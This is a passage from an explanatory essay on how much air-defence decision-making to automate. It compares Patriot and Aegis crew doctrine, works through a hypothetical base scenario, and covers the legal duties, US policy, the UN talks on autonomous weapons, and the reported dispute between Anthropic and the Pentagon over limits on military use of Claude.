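Patriot and Aegis offer much the same modes, but CSET argues that the Army favoured automated decisions with Patriot, while the Navy favoured human decisions with Aegis. The Army made automatic mode the default and trained its operators by rote. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

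The Navy's approach takes more people and probably more time, but its crews practise identification regularly and are better able to notice a wrong label. They can also make errors of their own, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

The Army and Navy approaches differ less than they seem to. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by CSET warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to seek other evidence. But it adds that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that follows this instruction acts just as a badly written automatic rule would. In the Army's case, a person apparently approved the shot at the Tornado. Aegis also automates more than the launch. One of its settings removes tracks from the display if they match the pattern of false ones, such as echoes from bad weather, so an error there could hide a real attacker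 from every sailor on watch.

The two services also had different jobs. Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave little time for a team to confer, while a cruiser's crew has to deal with aircraft and ships whose intentions are often unclear. CSET bases its comparison on a few accidents fifteen years apart. It also published the comparison a month before the Gettysburg incident, after which investigators criticised a Navy crew for relying too much on its technology. The comparison is good evidence that training and default settings shape what crews do, but too little to show which service's approach leads to fewer errors. CSET concludes that neither approach is fail-safe.

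### Three threats at one base

A hypothetical base near a civilian airport shows how these arrangements can work together. The base has long-range interceptors, a jammer, a gun with a range of 2 km and one officer who can authorise fire. A ballistic missile, an unidentified aircraft and twenty slow drones appear at once.

The missile is 80 seconds from impact. The machines need 15 seconds, the interceptor needs 40, and the interception has to happen at least 10 seconds before impact. That leaves 15 seconds. The officer can approve one shot in that time, but only by ignoring everything else. The commander has therefore set the system to fire automatically at any track that has been above 30 km and is heading for the base. The officer can still abort while the interceptor is in flight.

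An aircraft is 60 km away and approaching at 250 metres per second. The commander wants to stop any attacker before it comes within 20 km, a distance this aircraft will reach in 160 seconds. The machines take 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 22, which leaves the officer 128 seconds to decide whether to fire. The battery handles the aircraft in semi-automatic mode because the aircraft may be an airliner with a broken transponder.

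The drones are 15 km away, which leaves 248 seconds, but examining all twenty for 15 seconds each would take 300. The officer instead approves a zone over the sea where, for ten minutes, the gun may fire automatically at anything flying below 300 metres and slower than 70 metres per second. Helicopters and light aircraft also fit that description, so the officer first spends 30 seconds confirming that none are there. The jammer has 60 seconds to work on the drones as they fly from 5 km to 2 km away. If it stops twelve, eight remain, which is the most the gun can hit in time.

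| Threat | Time left for deciding | Mode | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 15 s | Automatic for tracks that have been above 30 km | The interceptor hits the target |
| Unidentified aircraft | 128 s | Semi-automatic | The battery holds fire |
| Twenty drones | 248 s | Automatic within an approved zone | The zone stays closed and the gun holds fire |

If the officer spends 30 seconds on the zone and 15 watching the missile, 83 seconds remain for the aircraft. That is enough time to call the airport and wait for an answer from headquarters, which took 36 seconds in an earlier example.

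The plan also needs a rule that relabelling a track cannot move it into a more automatic mode. If the software reclassifies the aircraft as a missile halfway through, the decision to fire should stay with the officer. A missile launched by the aircraft would be a new track with its own mode. The plan could still fail if the 128 seconds run out before the aircraft is identified, because holding fire would then risk the base. Jamming could also disturb the navigation of nearby airliners, a risk the commander would have to weigh before the attack.

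### Distinction and precaution when the judgement comes first

Defensive fire must meet the same basic legal duties as other attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The duty of distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at military objectives. The duty of precaution requires it to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available.

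Neither duty specifies when a person must exercise judgement. A commander who writes a firing rule can do much of the verification in advance by checking airline routes, testing the rule on recorded traffic and asking the authorities to close the airspace. Preparation makes more precautions feasible, so a commander who had a week to prepare has less excuse for omitting them than a crew surprised by a missile. The duty to suspend an attack continues after the rule takes effect, so somebody has to watch for changes and be able to switch the system off.

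Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the UN experts' discussions asked whether people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. The December 2025 draft left room for this. It called for a human to assess the legal obligations and would prohibit any use whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. But a weapon would still count as autonomous under the draft even if a person had set its target parameters.

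Judging in advance is safer for some targets than for others. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships, from those that are military only because of their current use. Its example of the second kind is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A missile remains a military objective throughout its flight, so a rule that classifies it as one in advance stays correct. An airliner chartered to carry troops, like the bus, can return to civilian use after the rule is written. An unidentified aircraft is harder still to judge in advance, because nobody yet knows which kind of object it is.

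The duty of distinction protects civilians, not friendly forces. The Patriot crews who shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 may have broken other rules, but they did not attack a civilian object. A system could therefore satisfy this duty and still be too dangerous to its own side for a commander to use.

### The American directive and the UN talks

American policy on autonomous weapons is set out in DoDD 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. In 2026, Hepworth and colleagues still called its definition of these weapons the most commonly cited. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and a commander can exercise that judgement when choosing a mode.

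Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. Another covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both apply only to fire at objects, not at people, and exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. Patriot would easily qualify when defending a base. Golden Dome's proposed interceptors in orbit probably would not count as local defence, so an automatic mode for them would need senior approval or a waiver. Because the directive is a policy, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

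States are discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report's definition covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without its operator intervening.

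Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it would seem to cover Patriot even when the crew has chosen semi-automatic mode. EJIL: Talk! points out a further difficulty with networks, in which different sensors and computers may contribute to each engagement. A radar might count as part of the weapon, and need its own legal review, just because it could supply data for an automatic shot. The U.S. Army's IBCS, which lets a launcher use tracks from many radars, would raise this question.

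The consensus required concessions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The ICRC had already objected in August that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and did not ban their use against people.

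The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the talks have so far produced no new binding limit on automatic air defence. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 states decide by consensus and that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented agreement. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules.

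### How much to delegate

The case for requiring human approval of every engagement is that a person can stop an error before it repeats, and that someone is clearly responsible for each shot. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for a less specific rule, a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. Whether an operator who can only veto has such control would depend on how much time and information they have. Strict approval is hardest to justify when the incoming missiles are fast, because it can mean no defence at all, and approval from an untrained crew may add little.

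Supervised automation for defence has wider support. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the ICRC does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that militaries already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. It warns that these restraints are loosening. The ICRC's proposed limit would allow automatic fire at a ballistic missile but not at an unidentified aircraft. Drones are a difficult case because a hobbyist's drone can look like an armed one. This position is weak where it relies on supervision, because a supervisor who has no time to intervene has no real control over the weapon.

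Supporters of wider delegation argue that opponents will use faster machines whether or not one's own side does. Lisa Porter argues that machines should run Golden Dome because of the speed and size of future attacks. Russia told the UN meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm under humanitarian law, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The argument from speed is stronger for defence than for planned strikes, which can usually wait. But if both sides delegate, one false engagement could provoke an automatic reply before anyone understands the mistake.

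The U.S. defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over who should set such limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might be critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to run them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He added that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

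Hegseth demanded access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose and accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. His spokesman said the Pentagon did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court.

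The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon extended to missile defence. The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon official had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile. According to a defence official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to missile defence uses. If that is right, the two sides disagreed less about missile defence than about who decides when a system is reliable enough for other targets. A commander with 15 seconds to act cannot ask a supplier for permission, so any limit has to be set beforehand. The developer knows more about how the model was trained and tested, while the military knows more about the conditions in which it would be used. A promise to stay within the law does not show that the model works. The Pentagon can rewrite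 its own directive, but it needs the other party's agreement to change a contract.
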